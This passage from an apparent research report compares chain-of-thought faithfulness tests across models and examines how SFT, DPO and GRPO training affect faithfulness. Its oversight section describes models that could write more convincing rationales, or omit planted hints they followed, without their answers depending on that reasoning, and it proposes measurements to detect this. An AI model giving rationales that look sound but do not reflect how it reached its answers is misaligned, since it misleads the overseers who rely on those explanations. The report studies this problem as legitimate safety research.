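| Model | OpenBookQA, unlearning | OpenBookQA, added mistake | StrategyQA, unlearning | StrategyQA, added mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.3 | 18.0 | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.6 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 48.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 35.7 | 48.2 | 30.2 |
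| Phi-3 | 46.2 | 38.5 | 22.2 | 49.7 |

More rationales counted as faithful under the unlearning test in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset in the full study. The gaps between tests are large, and the order reverses for Phi-3 on StrategyQA, so a faithfulness percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

Tutek and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound. If a model can reach the answer by several routes, removing one accurate step won't change it. Unlearning can also fail to remove the knowledge. But the figure could be too high if unlearning removes too much and the answer changes because the model lost related facts.

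The more important limitation for this report is that the method excludes every question where writing a rationale changes the answer, and those are the cases where the rationale most clearly mattered. The altered model also answers without a rationale, so the test provides little evidence about whether writing one helps it reach an answer.

In a sample of 100 cases, people rated how well a step supported the model's answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the steps' importance under unlearning, so readers can't be expected to find the steps that matter by looking for the most convincing ones.

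### Faithfulness before and after training

Sun and colleagues directly measured how SFT and DPO affect faithfulness, but they sorted the rationales by faithfulness score, not by the answer key. They sampled several answer-blind rationales for each question and scored them with one of the tests. They used the highest-scoring rationale as the SFT target and the chosen text for DPO, and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected text. They trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

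Averaged over all the tests, faithfulness scores rose by 0.013 after SFT and 0.020 after DPO, which are small gains on scales with a maximum of 1. The researchers attribute DPO's advantage to the contrast between more and less faithful rationales. Pairs sorted by the answer key instead contrast correct and incorrect rationales, and both may be equally unrelated to how the model would reach its answer.

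The next table shows Llama 3.1 8B's scores on OpenBookQA after DPO. Each row below the first shows a separate model trained to do well on one test.

| Trained for | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
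| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Even before training, replacing the whole rationale with dots lowered the answer's probability by only about 15 points. Training on the added-mistake test nearly doubled the model's score on it but worsened its paraphrasing score. The model may have become more sensitive to any change in the text, including changes that should not matter.

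A gain in accuracy is a poor guide to the gain in faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, SFT raised accuracy more than DPO did (7.8% against 6.3%) but had a smaller effect on faithfulness. On LogiQA, average accuracy barely changed with either method.

The researchers found that most gains on the text-changing tests came from agreement between the rationale and the answer. For example, one question asks for a good strategy to improve health, and the correct option is a spa trip. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B chose the spa trip but wrote that it might not improve general health. After training, its rationale connected the trip with rest, which the supplied fact described as good for health.

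Training on rationales for correct options could produce the same improvement, because the rationale in every target supports the answer at the end. But a model can learn to write rationales that support its answers without changing how it chooses those answers.

*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on Qwen2.5 models. At 14 billion parameters, GRPO scored 56.4% higher on an entailment-based measure of faithfulness and 29.9% higher when judged by a model. Both measures assess the written reasoning, so they can't show by themselves whether that reasoning produced the answer.

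### The concern for oversight

People who supervise a model may read its rationales to decide whether to trust its answers. Training on rationales sorted by the answer key could make that judgment harder. Neither the SFT loss nor the DPO loss measures whether the model's answer depends on its argument, so a model could keep choosing answers by word association while its explanations, including those for its remaining mistakes, become more convincing.

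The evidence for this concern is indirect. In both the LAS and unlearning studies, readers' ratings didn't reliably indicate faithfulness, so people might not notice if the rationales improved only in appearance. The rationales used for training can depend heavily on the supplied answer. Peng and colleagues compared rationales written with the answer supplied to ones written without it. Only 38% of the answer-supplied rationales from a neutral prompt fell in the range typical of independent reasoning. This doesn't show that a model trained on such rationales will rationalise its own answers.

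*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, however, found that models trained on the reasoning of stronger models depended heavily on their own written steps and often changed their answers after writing those steps. Ordinary instruction-tuned models changed their answers less often, and their reasoning often justified a choice they had already made. Learning to imitate written reasoning may therefore make a model rely more on the reasoning it writes. It is uncertain whether 50-word rationales for everyday questions have that effect, especially if their writer already had the answer.

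Comparing the same model before training, after SFT on correct-option rationales, and after DPO against wrong-option ones would show whether this training affects faithfulness. FRODO comes close, but its robustness results do not isolate the effect of DPO. Sun and colleagues sorted rationales by faithfulness and showed that SFT and DPO can raise faithfulness scores, but their experiments do not show that sorting by the answer key would do the same.

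A developer can run this comparison with four measurements on the same test questions:

| Measurement | What would support the concern |
|---|---|
| Answers with and without a rationale | Writing a rationale almost never changes the answer, even on hard questions |
| Early answering and added mistakes, with paraphrasing as a control | Accuracy or reader ratings rise, but sensitivity to real changes falls |
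| Assigned arguments for distractors, placed after the question | The model follows false arguments more often than before |
| Planted hints | The model follows hints as often as before but mentions them less |

The third measurement is needed because a model that accepts every argument will look faithful on the second. Ideally, a model changes its answer when its own reasoning changes in a relevant way, but can still reject a bad argument from someone else. These goals partly conflict, because a mistake added to the model's reasoning is itself a bad argument, and a capable model may correct it.

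Hint experiments need more questions than accuracy tests because only the cases where the model follows the hint count. If a hint changes the answer to 15% of CommonsenseQA's 1,221 development questions, about 183 cases remain. If the rationales mention the hint in 70% of those cases, that mention rate has a standard error of 3.4 points, and a difference between two versions of the model has to be about nine points to be statistically significant. Training may also change which questions the hint affects, so the developer should report the number of affected answers alongside the mention rate, and compare the two versions on the questions where both followed the hint.
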